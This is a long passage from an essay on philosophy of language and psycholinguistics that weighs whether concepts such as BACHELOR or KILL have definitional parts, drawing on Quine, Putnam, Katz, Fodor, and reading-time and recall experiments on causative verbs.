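Pitt also argues that postulates miss generalisations. Suppose a logician represented "Bob has a father" as P and "Someone has a father" as Q, then added the rule "if P, then Q". She would get the right answer, but she would need another rule for "Bob has a car" and "Someone has a car", and would miss the form the two inferences share. Pitt thinks an atomist who writes separate postulates linking "father", "uncle" and "bull" to "male" makes the same mistake, because all three inferences drop everything but MALE.

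The objection is weaker than it looks, because definitions, like postulates, have to link each word to MALE separately. Verbs like "kill", "break" and "melt" might be the best case for Pitt, since one rule for CAUSE would cover them all. But an atomist can write a postulate from KILL(x, y) to CAUSE(x, DIE(y)) and use the same rule for CAUSE, so each verb needs one stored fact on either account. Pitt's argument would be stronger if the shared structure also explained something else, such as how the verbs behave in sentences.

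His other objection is that postulates treat unlike inferences alike. "Bob is blue, so Bob is coloured" seems to depend on what "blue" means, while "Bob has two parents, so Bob has fewer than six parents" seems to depend on arithmetic. With postulates, both depend on an unstated conditional. The atomist can answer this example, because arithmetic already covers the inference about parents and she needs no special postulate for it. But people accept a huge number of conditionals, including "if something is gold, it is a metal" and "if someone is a bachelor, he is under ten feet tall". The atomist has to say which of them are meaning postulates and which are ordinary beliefs. Defenders of definitions must likewise say which facts belong in a definition.

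### Quine's challenge

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) argued that nobody had found a principled way to separate truths that hold by meaning from truths that hold by fact. He accepted that "No unmarried man is married" stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes such a truth if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym, "unmarried man", so he asked what makes two expressions synonyms.

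Dictionaries don't settle which inferences hold by meaning, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike. Quine made an exception for terms that someone deliberately introduces as abbreviations. Two expressions can also differ in meaning even if swapping them in ordinary statements never makes a true one false. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are such a pair. We could tell them apart with the word "necessarily", because it is necessary that bachelors are unmarried but not that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But this works only if "necessarily" means "analytically", and analyticity is what we were trying to explain, so Quine compared the argument to "a closed curve in space".

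He also considered languages that logicians invent, in which they can list the rules of meaning. As far as he could see, only the heading at the top of the page separated the sentences on the list from the language's other truths. In a later version of the essay, he added that asking which truths are postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since any point can be one, depending on the journey.

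Quine himself held that beliefs face the evidence together. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not which belief to give up, so a determined person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and no belief is safe from revision. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes a case in which the Ontario Supreme Court had to decide whether the law could limit marriage to heterosexual couples. In statements submitted by the two sides, one philosopher held that heterosexuality was part of the meaning of "marriage", and another denied it. Quine would ask what evidence could show that one of them was right about the meaning and not just reporting a firm conviction.

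### Cats that turn out to be robots

Putnam (1962) imagined discovering that cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. The discovery seems conceivable, and most of us would probably report it by saying that cats had turned out to be robots. But if CAT contained ANIMAL, "cats are animals" would be analytic, and we could not discover that cats were robots, just as we could not discover a married bachelor. Putnam (1970) made the general point in *Is Semantics Possible?*, using the example of "lemon". On the traditional view, every property in the definition of "lemon" gives an analytic truth about lemons.

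Katz replied that we ought to say there are no cats. On his account, "cats have turned out to be robots" is a loose way of saying that the things we have been calling "cats" are robots. Putnam answered in 1975 that one could excuse any sentence with a paraphrase like this. He also thought that "there are no cats in the world" would be the strange thing to say in these circumstances. That seems right, at least for someone who has one of the robots as a pet.

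Putnam thought that the same applied to most nouns, including "bottle". He borrowed an example from the philosopher Rogers Albritton, in which we cut pencils open and find nerves, and then watch the pencils spawn. If this is conceivable, "pencils are artifacts" isn't analytic. It may still be necessary, because if pencils are artifacts, then no organism could be a pencil, however much it looked like one. Putnam admitted that Katz's reply was more plausible here, and that we might say either that pencils were organisms or that there were no pencils. He even imagined that paediatricians might turn out to be Martian spies and not doctors. He made an exception for words like "hunter", which gets its meaning from "hunt".

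The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* suggests that Putnam and Katz could both be right. The mental entry for "cat" might include ANIMAL as a default, which speakers can override when they learn something surprising. "Cats are animals" would then be analytic and, in Putnam's story, false. This may be a sensible account of words, but it gives up the definitional view's central claim that a concept's parts determine what it applies to, since cats could lack a property that CAT contains.

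### What is at stake

Even if Quine's argument is right, bachelors are men and the inference about Max is as reliable as before. BACHELOR could still be complex, because the structure of a mental symbol is a fact about the mind, and one symbol could contain another even if no sentence were analytic.

The argument does threaten a common way of identifying a concept's parts. Rodrigues (2020), in *Problemas da analiticidade na semântica conceitual*, explains that defining "kill" as "cause to die" treats the connection with death as analytic, while the connection with crime is synthetic. A linguist who includes DIE in KILL and leaves out CRIME is relying on that distinction. If she can't say what the distinction is, she can't tell from people finding an inference compelling whether she has found a part of the concept or a belief that everyone holds.

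Quine went much further, concluding that there is no fact about whether two expressions mean the same. This seems to imply that there are no facts about what people think. Neither side in the dispute over atomism can accept that, since both explain what people do by what they think. Fodor hopes to avoid this conclusion by holding that concepts get their content from causal links with the world, so that DOG means dog whether or not "dogs are animals" is analytic.

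Many philosophers have thought that Quine went too far. According to Callaway, Putnam was one of them, and held in 1962 that some statements about bachelors are analytic. García-Carpintero, in *Vindicating Analyticity*, cites a survey in which more than 60% of philosophers favoured some distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

Katz's defence rests on his view that a theory of meaning starts with clear cases, such as sentences that any speaker finds ambiguous or synonymous, and looks for structures that explain them. We then define ambiguity, synonymy and similar notions in terms of those structures, and use the definitions to decide the unclear cases. Quine said he couldn't tell whether "everything green is extended" was analytic, and blamed the word "analytic". On Katz's approach, a good enough theory might eventually settle the question. According to Notre Dame Philosophical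 Reviews' *Sense, Reference, and Philosophy*, Katz held that a sentence is analytic because of how the meanings of its words contain one another, whereas Frege thought it was analytic because of logic. "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" follows logically from "bachelors are unmarried", but the moon is not part of the meaning of "bachelor". Pitt reports that Quine conceded that Katz's arguments limited the force of his own.

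Katz's data are speakers' judgments, but speakers may not be able to tell what they know about meanings from what they know about things. One linguistics textbook claims that "fly" requires a subject with wings and marks "the goat flew north" as deviant. But missiles fly without wings, and a flying goat is surprising because of what we know about goats. Sentences that seem contradictory also behave differently from ungrammatical ones. "Some bachelor is married" sounds wrong by itself, but "Sue denied that some bachelor is married" is fine. "Sue likes pistachios at all" is wrong even inside a longer sentence, such as "It is widely believed that Sue likes pistachios at all". This is some evidence that the oddity of "Some bachelor is married" comes from our concepts or beliefs and not from the rules of English, though it doesn't show whether concepts or beliefs are responsible.

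### Why some truths feel analytic

An atomist who rejects analyticity still has to explain why "bachelors are unmarried" feels different from "bachelors are under ten feet tall". Quine explained the difference by saying that some beliefs are so central to our thinking that we would give them up only under extreme pressure. But "there have been black dogs" is about as secure as a belief can be, and nobody thinks it is true by definition. "A beard is facial hair" does seem true by definition, although we could give it up without changing much else that we believe.

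Fodor proposed a better explanation, adapted from Putnam. We can find out whether Max is a bachelor in many ways, such as asking his friends or noticing that he lives alone. These work only because Max's sex and marital status settle the question, and we can check those without asking his friends. Fodor suggested that a truth feels analytic when it states the test on which all the other tests depend. This may also explain why "male father" sounds redundant and "mortal father" does not, since we use maleness, but not mortality, to tell who is a father.

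The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers polio as a counterexample. At one time, people could probably identify polio only by symptoms such as paralysis, and every other test, such as asking a doctor, depended on those symptoms. Yet "all polio cases involve paralysis" was never analytic. Fodor could reply that people assumed the symptoms had a hidden cause, as they assume the visible features of cats do, but that nobody assumes this about bachelors.

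The Encyclopedia also points out that doctors who replaced the test for polio wouldn't seem to be changing the meaning of the word, but a feminist who proposed calling unmarried women "bachelors" would. Fodor can account for this without analyticity. A new test would still detect the same disease, whereas the feminist's proposal would link the word to a different property, which on his theory changes its meaning.

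RED is more of a problem for Fodor's explanation. The basic test for whether something is red is to look at it in good light, without first having to establish that it is coloured. So the explanation doesn't account for why "red things are coloured" feels analytic, and this was the example that seemed to favour postulates over definitions.

### A dilemma for atomists

Atomists must also decide whether their postulates help to fix what concepts mean. If they do, nobody has BACHELOR unless she is disposed to infer MAN from it. "Bachelors are men" is then analytic, and atomists have to answer Quine's question about which conditionals count as rules of meaning. Fodor would also have to give up his claim that having one concept never requires having another. Atomism would survive, because BACHELOR could still have no parts. But atomists would need to separate meaning from collateral information,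 and avoiding that task was supposed to be one of atomism's attractions.

Fodor takes the other option, that postulates do not fix meaning. The postulate about bachelors and men is then just a belief that almost everyone holds firmly, with the same standing as the belief about their height. He can add that bachelors are necessarily men, as 2 is necessarily prime, so the inference never leads from truth to falsehood. But he has to allow that a person could have BACHELOR and sincerely deny that bachelors are men. He once pointed out that the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley thought chairs were mental, and that Berkeley obviously had the concept CHAIR. But Berkeley could still recognise chairs as well as anyone. It is harder to say what would connect a person's symbol with bachelors if she denied both that they were men and that they were unmarried. Fodor's best answer is probably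 that she could rely on other people, as Putnam did with elms.

Paul Horwich has proposed a way to distinguish meaning from belief without the notions that Quine distrusted. On his account, the meaning of a word depends on the use that explains all its other uses. People call blood, roses and stop signs "red" because they apply the word to things that look a certain way in good light, and not the other way round. If inferring MAN and UNMARRIED from BACHELOR similarly explains everything else people do with the concept, those inferences fix its meaning, and the belief about height does not. This could work for many everyday words but is less promising for scientific terms such as "positron", because scientists revise whole clusters of claims together and there may be no single use that explains the rest.

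Even if Horwich is right about BACHELOR, his account would not settle the dispute between atomists and their opponents over whether such concepts have parts. A thinker could draw an inference that fixes a concept's meaning either by taking the concept apart or by applying a rule to a simple symbol.

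## Looking for the parts in experiments

Taking a concept apart leads to the same conclusions as applying a rule to it, but one might take more mental work than the other. "John killed Mary" should be harder to understand if KILL consists of CAUSE and DIE than if it is a single symbol. So since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether words with complex definitions take longer to understand or leave less room in memory for the rest of the sentence.

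These tests assume that people recover a concept's parts whenever they understand the word, and that each additional part takes some time or memory. Fodor and the psychologist Walter Kintsch both relied on this complexity assumption in the 1970s. It is natural for anyone who thinks that people have definitions in their heads and use them, but the definitional view doesn't strictly need it. Someone who takes meanings to be abstract objects, as Katz came to do, can ignore reaction times.

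For phrases, the assumption seems to be right. In 1974 Kintsch counted the separate claims, or propositions, in sentences. "The travelers noticed a restaurant" contains one. "The excited audience applauded" contains two, the second being that the audience was excited. According to Stan and de Almeida (2023), in *Do concepts decompose?*, he found that sentences with more propositions were harder to recall, whatever their length. In *Still Looking for Structural Complexity Effects in Lexical Concepts*, de Almeida and Fodor (1996) listed four attempts, including Kintsch's, to show that parts inside words also make them harder to process, and counted all four as failures.

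### Bachelors without wives

Negation slows people down, and BACHELOR supposedly contains NOT. In 1975 the linguist Janet Fodor, with Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett, used this to test whether the concept has that hidden part. Participants judged whether the premise that practically all the men in a room are bachelors implies that few of them have wives. Other versions replaced "bachelors" with "unmarried" or "not married". If BACHELOR contains NOT, the version with "bachelors" should be about as hard as the one with "unmarried".

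Gonsalves (1990) reports in *The Representation of Word Meaning* that "not married" was the hardest, "unmarried" easier and "bachelor" the easiest. Verbs such as "doubt" and "deny", which mean something like "not believe" and "say that it is not so", were also easier than an explicit "not". The researchers concluded that people do not break "bachelor" down into parts that include a negative.

Gonsalves thinks that Katz's definitions can explain the same results. Katz drew meanings as towers of conditions. In Gonsalves's version, "not married" denies a tower with five levels: the man has a property, which is a state, which is social, which consists in having a spouse. Denying the whole tower leaves open which of the five levels fails. "Unmarried" puts the negative two levels lower, which leaves three possibilities, and "bachelor" puts it at the bottom, which leaves one. The order of difficulty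 matches the order of these numbers.

But Gonsalves drew the towers after the results were in, and on his own analysis "bachelor" also contains OBJECT, PHYSICAL, HUMAN, ADULT and MALE. These parts apparently don't make the word any harder to read. So he can keep the definition only if he gives up the idea that every part adds difficulty.

The atomist also has to explain the speed of the inference. Judging it requires getting from bachelors to men who have no wives, and on the postulate account a person does this by applying a rule that contains a negative, so that step must be very quick. The experiment is still awkward for anyone who thinks that readers replace "bachelor" with its definition, because such a reader would have to process "unmarried" and more besides.

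### Selling and giving

Extra parts in a verb's meaning might also make a sentence easier to remember. Selling someone a book involves giving it to her and getting money in return, so under the complexity assumption, people should remember "the man sold the woman a book" less well than "the man gave the woman a book". The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1981), in *Verb semantic structures in memory for sentences*, tested this prediction against the idea that people remember a sentence better when the verb's parts connect the people in it. Selling connects the man and the woman twice, through the book and through the money. Sending also adds something to giving, perhaps that the man causes the book to reach her, but it doesn't connect the two people any further.

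Gentner's participants heard sentences like these and then tried to recall the woman when given the man as a cue. According to Gonsalves, they did much better with "sold" than with "gave" or "sent".

This is good evidence that people take in the details of what a verb means, and evidence against the complexity assumption. It is less clear whether it supports the view that concepts have parts. People know from experience that selling involves payment, and an atomist can say that hearing "sold" brings this knowledge to mind. A richer scene is presumably easier to remember whether the details come from the concept or from beliefs attached to it. De Almeida and Fodor's list of failures omits Gentner's study, which makes the record up to 1996 look more one-sided than it was.

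### Killing and hitting

In their 1980 attack on definitions, Fodor and colleagues tried a different measure, asking people to rate how closely two words in a sentence are related. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt had used such ratings to study grammar. He found that in "John drove to the store and walked home", people rated "John" as equally related to "drove" and "walked", although it is next to only "drove". Fodor and colleagues took this to show that the ratings reflect structure below the surface of the sentence.

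In "John hit Mary", John and Mary are the subject and object of one verb. If "killed" means "caused to die", then "John killed Mary" has two underlying clauses, with John as the subject of CAUSE and Mary as the subject of DIE. People should then rate John and Mary as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary". Fodor and colleagues first checked the ratings on other pairs, such as "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". Eating relates John to an actual apple, but wanting may not. The ratings differed for these pairs, but did not differ between causative verbs such as "kill" and ordinary verbs such as "hit".

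Pitt argues that this procedure faces a dilemma. If Fodor and colleagues had tested "kill" first and found nothing, the ratings might have been too crude. So they checked the ratings first, but on pairs whose differences, by their own account, have nothing to do with definitions. Success on those pairs doesn't show that the ratings could detect a definition if there were one. Pitt also doubts that Levelt had found anything below the surface of the sentence, since "John" may just be the ordinary subject of the whole phrase "drove to the store and walked home".

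The dilemma is too strong as a general rule. Nobody can check a test on definitions without first agreeing that some words have them, so under this rule no failure to find definitions could ever count against them. It seems enough to check the test on undisputed structure that closely resembles the disputed structure. "John caused Mary to die" would have been a much better check than "John wanted an apple", because it explicitly has the two clauses that "killed" is said to have in its definition.

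Gergely and Bever (1986), in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs*, found a worse problem with the ratings. They used three techniques to show that people's sense of how related two words are depends on how concrete and definite the things mentioned are, how intensely the people interact, and how directly one affects the other, rather than on how far apart the words are in the structure of the sentence. Killing is a very intense interaction, so people might rate John and Mary as closely related even if DIE had a clause of its own.

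Gergely and Bever then proposed that causative verbs have two levels of meaning. One is a structure with meaningful parts, which marks the verb as causative but does not define it. The other is a stereotype of the events the verb usually describes, which varies with context and determines when people use the word. KILL could then contain CAUSE without having a definition, much as KNOWLEDGE might contain TRUE. Their rating experiments can't support the first level, since they had just shown that ratings don't measure structure. The case for the first level rests on how children come to use these verbs.

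De Almeida and Fodor used reaction times instead of ratings. Their participants read a sentence, saw its verb flashed behind a visual mask, and then responded to the noun that had been the verb's object. Response times were meant to show how closely the subject and object were related in the underlying sentence. They differed reliably between verbs like "expect" and verbs like "persuade" (p < .001, a difference chance alone would rarely produce), but not between causative and ordinary transitive verbs (p = .376).

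The check is again open to question. Fodor and colleagues thought that "expected the man to leave" and "persuaded the man to leave" differ in grammar. Gergely and Bever attributed the difference in ratings to meaning, because someone who persuades a man changes what he intends to do. If they are right, the new method may also have detected how strongly one person affects another.

An experiment on eye movements avoids these problems. Rayner and Duffy (1986), in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, recorded how long readers looked at particular words. Readers looked longer at rare words than at common ones, so the method could detect at least one kind of difficulty. But they looked no longer at causative verbs, negative verbs, or verbs like "know", which imply that what follows is true, than at the verbs chosen for comparison.

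### Verbs that take longer

The best-known evidence that extra parts take longer to process came from a narrower kind of part, the event template. An event template is a skeleton of a verb's meaning, which linguists propose to explain what sentences the verb can appear in. "Break" has the template x CAUSE (y BECOME BROKEN), because something outside a window has to break it. "Bloom" has only y BECOME IN BLOOM, because the cause is in the flower. McKoon and Macfarland (2002), in *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs*, predicted that verbs like "break" would take longer to process than verbs like "bloom", and found that they did in four experiments.

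| Task | People | Verbs like "break" | Verbs like "bloom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting nonsense, such as "Some painters germinate medals" | 20 | 1,885 ms | 1,752 ms |
| Reading short sentences, such as "The flowers bloomed" | 62 | 1,664 ms | 1,557 ms |
| Reading sentences with an object, such as "Acid rain corroded the building" | 12 | 2,561 ms | 2,405 ms |
| Deciding whether a string of letters is a word | 78 | 761 ms | 728 ms |

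In the nonsense sentences, McKoon and Macfarland could put both kinds of verb into the same frame and compare "Some painters abate medals" with "Some painters germinate medals". The last task used no sentences. They matched the two sets of verbs for how common they are and how easily people can picture what they describe, and they matched the sentences in the reading experiments for plausibility. How often a verb takes an object in ordinary English made no consistent difference.

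Even so, the comparison is between different verbs, which may differ in ways the experiments didn't control for. Gruber and Gibson (2004) raised this problem about McKoon and Macfarland's earlier experiments, where some of the situations might have been more plausible than others. A similar worry applies to the short sentences in the 2002 study, because people rated pairs such as "flowers" and "bloom" as more closely associated (3.6 out of 5) than the pairs for verbs like "break" (2.8). When McKoon and Macfarland looked only at 12 sentences with similar ratings, the gap shrank from 107 ms to 66 ms. This suggests that familiar pairings account for some of the original gap, but not all of it.

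It is also hard to tell which verbs have the longer template. Linguists first sorted them by intuition. McKoon and Macfarland tested two earlier sorting rules on about 180 million words of English, and neither worked. They kept the classes because of a new rule, that when a verb like "erode" has a concrete object, its subject is usually a natural force, such as high tides. On their list, "shrivel" and "oxidize" have an outside cause but "wither" and "rust" do not, although rusting is a kind of oxidation. They can reply that a template shows how speakers describe an event, not what happens in it. That is consistent, but it means we can't check the classification by looking at the events.

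A year later, Gennari and Poeppel (2003), in *Processing correlates of lexical semantic complexity*, compared verbs for events with verbs for states. Keane (2013), in *Lexical Decomposition in Understanding*, gives "build" as an example of an event verb and "know" as an example of a state verb. Many linguists think event verbs have more complex meanings, because building something causes it to exist, while knowing something doesn't cause anything in particular. People took longer to read event verbs in sentences, and also took longer to decide whether they were words. But building and knowing differ in many other ways, and some of those differences probably affected reading too.

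### The same verb with and without a cause

Comparing two uses of the same verb removes much of this uncertainty. "The sun melted the ice" mentions a cause and "the ice melted" does not, but the verb looks and sounds the same in both. In *The Costs of Zero-Derived Causativity in English*, Levinson and Brennan (2016) had people read questions such as "What did the lever open in the little dollhouse?" and "When did the door open in the little dollhouse?" one word at a time. Readers can tell before they reach "open" whether it will have an object. Since an extra object might itself take time to process, the researchers included verbs like "clean", which can also appear with or without an object but have the same sort of meaning either way.

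People took longer with "open" when something did the opening, but "clean" showed no such pattern. Both questions involved much the same knowledge about opening things, so the extra time probably comes from the added cause.

The result is hard to reconcile with McKoon and Macfarland's account, on which a verb has a single template, so that "the window broke" involves a cause just as much as "John broke the window" does. If they are right, a verb like "open" should be equally complex in the two questions. Levinson and Brennan's prediction came from theories on which only the version with an object contains CAUSE. Both experiments found extra processing, but the parts proposed to explain it can't both be there as described.

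The result also doesn't show that the extra part belongs to the concept. Some languages, such as Japanese, have an audible suffix that turns "go" into "make go", and several linguists think that English verbs like "open" have a silent ending of the same sort. If so, a reader who understands "the lever opened the door" combines OPEN with CAUSE much as she combines WOODEN with TABLE, and an atomist can accept this while holding that OPEN itself is simple. Levinson and Brennan also recorded magnetic activity in the brain. The pattern suggested that readers were processing a more complex word, but it didn't settle whether the complexity was in the meaning or in the form.

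Levinson (2022), in *Beyond Surprising*, tested whether readers might be slower on the version with a cause just because it is less predictable, since people expect boats to sink more than they expect explosions to sink things. She estimated the predictability of each word with GPT-2, a language model that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. When 90 people read the sentences one word at a time, they were again slower when there was a cause, but adding the cause to a statistical model that already included predictability did not improve the model's fit. Another 60 people did a maze task, in which readers choose between the right next word and a wrong one at every step. They took about 255 ms longer on "sink" when the sentence included a cause, and predictability did not explain the difference.

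### Repeating the experiments

Some earlier results have not held up. Levinson, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking Events in English*, reused Gennari and Poeppel's sentences and a set from a 2011 study by McKoon and Jessica Love, which had found that verbs like "chip" take longer to process than verbs like "bang". Chipping a tile changes it, but banging it may not. Levinson and colleagues ran three tasks, with 75, 131 and 48 people, and found no reliable slowdown in any of them.

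For Gennari and Poeppel's sentences, the estimated slowdown in ordinary word-by-word reading was 0.6%, with a margin of error from about 2% faster to 3% slower, which leaves little room for a large effect. In the maze task the estimate was 4%, with a margin from about 1% faster to nearly 10% slower, which is compatible with no slowdown or quite a large one. The study did not repeat the 2002 experiments with "break" and "bloom", so those results still stand, but similar findings by similar methods now look less secure.

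One comparison did replicate. People took about 12% longer over "angered" than over "hated" in sentences such as "the critic angered the popular actress", and predictability again didn't account for it. "Anger" plausibly means something like "cause to be angry", while "hate" involves no cause. But the delay could instead come from a difference in grammar, since the person with the feeling is the object of "angered" and the subject of "hated".

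### Bananas, fish and bathtubs

If a concept has parts, speaking should involve them too. Some theories of word production hold that a speaker finds the word "mother" through FEMALE and PARENT, and others that she finds it directly from a single symbol, MOTHER. *The use of conceptual components in language production* (Redmann, FitzPatrick and colleagues, 2014) introduces the question with this example, but its experiments were about colour. In the most relevant one, 32 Dutch speakers named grey pictures of things with a typical colour, such as bananas, and things without one, such as bicycles. Before each picture they saw either a box in a suitable colour or a black and white checkerboard.

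If speakers found the word "banana" partly through the concept YELLOW, seeing a yellow box first should have helped them. But speakers took 1,013 ms to name objects with a typical colour after a coloured box and 1,012 ms after a checkerboard. Electrical recordings from the scalp suggested that the colour made it harder to find the word, perhaps because yellow also brings lemons to mind. Redmann and colleagues take this as evidence against theories on which single features lead directly to words. The result is only weak evidence about definitions, though, because YELLOW wouldn't be part of a definition of BANANA, since unripe bananas are green. A better test would prompt people with FEMALE or PARENT before showing them a picture of a mother. Redmann and colleagues also point out that theories with and without decomposition often make the same predictions.

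De Almeida and his collaborators have more recently returned to verbs. In *Does semantic composition rely on predicate decomposition?*, Antal and de Almeida (2022) had 50 people read sentences that began "John cooked the fish dry" or "John cooked the fish naked". In the first, the cooking makes the fish dry, so on a decompositional analysis the sentence contains an extra CAUSE and an extra change. In the second, John happens to be naked. People took longer to read the second, which should be simpler on that analysis. There was no such difference between "wiped the plates clean" and "carried the plates clean".

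This is weak evidence against parts inside verbs. Readers have to connect "naked" with John, further back in the sentence, and may be a little startled by the word. That could easily hide a small added difficulty in reading "dry". The extra cause also comes from combining "cook" with "dry", not from "cook" alone.

Stan and de Almeida's experiment is better designed for the purpose. They adapted Kintsch's recall method to single verbs and kept the rest of the sentence the same:

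- "The maid drained the tub" was no harder to recall than "The maid examined the tub", although "drain" supposedly contains CAUSE and "examine" does not.
- "The maid sanitized the tub" was harder than either. Its ending, "-ize", marks it openly as causative.
- "Re-examined" was no harder than "examined", so having an extra piece of word does not matter by itself.
- "The maid caused the tub to drain" was harder than "The maid drained the tub".

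The comparison with "caused the tub to drain" answers much of Pitt's objection. People recalled a sentence less well when it stated the cause openly, so the method can detect the structure that "drained" is meant to contain, but it detected none in "drained". However, "caused the tub to drain" is clumsy and suggests that the maid did something indirect, such as knocking out the plug. "Sanitize" may also be harder because it is less familiar, unless the verbs were well matched. Still, a defender of definitions can no longer say that nobody has tried the test on the right kind of structure.

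### What a missing cost can show

The table sets the main results beside what the complexity assumption predicts.

| Study | Prediction if each part has a cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Janet Fodor and others, 1975 | "Bachelor" is as hard as "unmarried" | "Bachelor" was easier |
| Gentner | "Sold" gives worse recall than "gave" | "Sold" gave better recall |
| Fodor and colleagues | John and Mary seem less related in "killed" than in "hit" | No difference |
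| Rayner and Duffy | Readers look longer at causative verbs | No difference |
| de Almeida and Fodor | Times differ for causative and ordinary verbs | No reliable difference |
| McKoon and Macfarland | Verbs like "break" take longer than verbs like "bloom" | 33 to 156 ms longer |
| Gennari and Poeppel | Event verbs take longer than state verbs | Longer, but not when repeated in 2025 |
| Levinson and Brennan | "Open" takes longer with a cause | Longer |
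| Levinson | "Sink" takes longer with a cause | About 255 ms longer in the maze task |
| Antal and de Almeida | "Cooked the fish dry" takes longer than "cooked the fish naked" | "Naked" took longer |
| Stan and de Almeida | "Drained" is harder to recall than "examined" | No difference |

A failure to find extra processing difficulty is evidence against parts only if the experiment would probably have detected it, and no theory of definitions predicts how large the effect should be. Recovering one extra concept might take 100 ms or only 2 ms, and none of these experiments could detect a 2 ms difference. Several null results from different methods are more persuasive than one, but they rule out only large effects.

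A defender of definitions can also say that people store familiar combinations whole. Someone who has heard "kill" thousands of times may retrieve CAUSE and DIE in one step, much as a fluent reader takes in a short word without spelling it out. KILL would still have parts, just as the word still has letters. This would explain why "caused the tub to drain", which people have to put together on the spot, is harder to process than "drained".

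Whether it saves the definitional view depends on what people retrieve. If they retrieve a structure that still contains CAUSE and DIE, then everyone who thinks about killing uses both concepts, as the view requires, and only the complexity assumption was wrong. But if they retrieve a new symbol that stands for the structure, which a person can unpack when she needs to, then most of her thoughts about killing don't contain CAUSE at all. The definition would explain how she acquired the concept, and perhaps how she draws inferences from it, but the atomist would be right about the concept she thinks with.

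It is hard to distinguish these possibilities using reaction times, because a close association between KILL and DIE would have much the same effects as containment. Pitt suggests asking people directly whether phrases are redundant and timing their answers, expecting that more complex meanings should take measurably different times to judge. Judgments of redundancy are closer to what definitions are supposed to explain. But an atomist could predict the same times from the number of rules a person must apply, so the test would need words for which the two accounts predict different times.

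The positive results are inconclusive too, because an atomist can say that hearing "break" leads people to think of a breaker, which takes time whether or not that thought is part of the concept. She would still have to explain why the extra thought comes so reliably with some verbs, even in a task that only requires people to recognise a word. The 33 ms difference in that task came from a small number of verbs, so the simplest explanation is probably that the verbs were not matched for familiarity.

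The extra difficulty of "open", "sink" and "angered" is harder to dismiss as an effect of familiarity, because predictability doesn't account for it in at least two of the three cases. But in all three, the grammar of the sentence changes along with the meaning. If a silent ending is responsible, it should also be there in "drained the tub", and Stan and de Almeida found no sign of it in recall. The two findings may be compatible, because a delay of a quarter of a second at the verb might be over long before anyone tries to remember the sentence. Linguists have mostly tried to find out whether English verbs have such an ending by looking at the sentences in which the verbs can appear.

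## Evidence from grammar and from children's errors

Verbs such as "break", "melt", "open" and "sink" can appear with or without a causer, but "hit" can't. "John hit the window" is fine, while "the window hit" can't mean that something struck it. English speakers seem to apply a rule that depends on what the verb means, rather than memorising this verb by verb. When people began to say that a faulty update had "bricked" their phone, they could also say that the phone had "bricked". Many linguists conclude that verb meanings have parts that affect grammar.

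### Verbs that behave alike

The linguist Beth Levin sorted about 3,000 English verbs into some 85 classes by the sentences they can appear in. Stringer (2011), in *The lexical interface in L1 acquisition*, illustrates her method with four verbs that seem similar at first.

| Verb | "Harry … at the pastry" | "Sally … Harry on the arm" | "This surface … easily" | Proposed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
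| cut | yes | yes | yes | CAUSE, CHANGE OF STATE, CONTACT, MOTION |
| crack | no | no | yes | CAUSE, CHANGE OF STATE |
| stroke | no | yes | no | CONTACT |
| whack | yes | yes | no | CONTACT, MOTION |

The parts account for the pattern if the sentence with "at" requires CONTACT and MOTION, the one with "on the arm" requires CONTACT, and the one with "easily" requires CHANGE OF STATE. They also predict how other verbs behave. "Rip" and "snap" behave like "crack", "tickle" and "pat" like "stroke", and "kick" and "hit" like "whack". John can hit a window without changing its state, so "the window hit" has no change to describe.

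The list doesn't predict everything. "Cut" has CAUSE and CHANGE OF STATE, yet "the bread cut" can't mean that the bread came apart. The usual explanation is that cutting requires someone or something to use a sharp edge, and that a verb that specifies what the causer does can't drop its causer. This seems right, but the rule depends on a detail that isn't among the four parts.

### The template for "break"

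Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav replaced such lists with event templates, which also show how the parts fit together. The template for "break" starts from the state of the window afterwards, which is BROKEN. Adding the change into that state gives the template for "the window broke", where y stands for the window:

[y BECOME BROKEN]

Adding a causer, x, gives the template for "John broke the window":

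[x CAUSE [y BECOME BROKEN]]

Only BROKEN is specific to "break", and linguists call it the root. Replacing it with MELTED gives the template for "melt", which is why the two verbs behave alike grammatically. "Hit" has a different template, in which x acts on y but y need not change.

Jackendoff builds much the same structure from functions. One function combines a thing and a property into a STATE, another turns that STATE into the EVENT of its coming about, and a third, CAUSE, combines a thing with that EVENT to make a larger EVENT.

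A template doesn't define a verb. "Break" and "shatter" differ in meaning but have the same template, and the linguist Jane Grimshaw said that, linguistically speaking, they are synonyms. The same root can also appear in two templates. Acquaviva (2014) notes in *Roots, concepts, and word structure* that you can shovel snow from a path or shovel sand onto a truck, so "shovel" describes removing something in one case and putting it somewhere in the other.

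### Doing it again

The best evidence that a verb like "open" has a hidden part may be the word "again". "John opened the door again" can mean that he had opened it before. It can also mean that he returned the door to being open, even if he had never touched it before. On the second reading, "again" applies only to the door's being open. Harley, in *Lexical decomposition in modern syntactic theory*, compares "Mary made John sick again", which has the same two readings. Everyone agrees that "again" can combine there with either "sick" or the whole of "made John sick". The simplest explanation for "open" is that it too has a part meaning that the door is open. "John opened the door for five minutes" is further evidence, because it normally means that the door stayed open for five minutes.

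An atomist could say that listeners know what opening does to a door and apply "again" to the result. Some linguists defend accounts without hidden structure, but others reply that these need complicated extra rules of interpretation for a case that looks exactly like "made John sick again".

In many languages the extra causal part of the verb's meaning is audible. Hiaki, a language of Mexico and Arizona, uses "hamte" when a window breaks and "hamta" when John breaks it. Harley reports that Hiaki and Japanese each have hundreds of such pairs. Persian has only 80 to 100 simple verbs and forms the rest as phrases. For example, "donkey becoming" means getting fooled and "donkey doing" means fooling someone.

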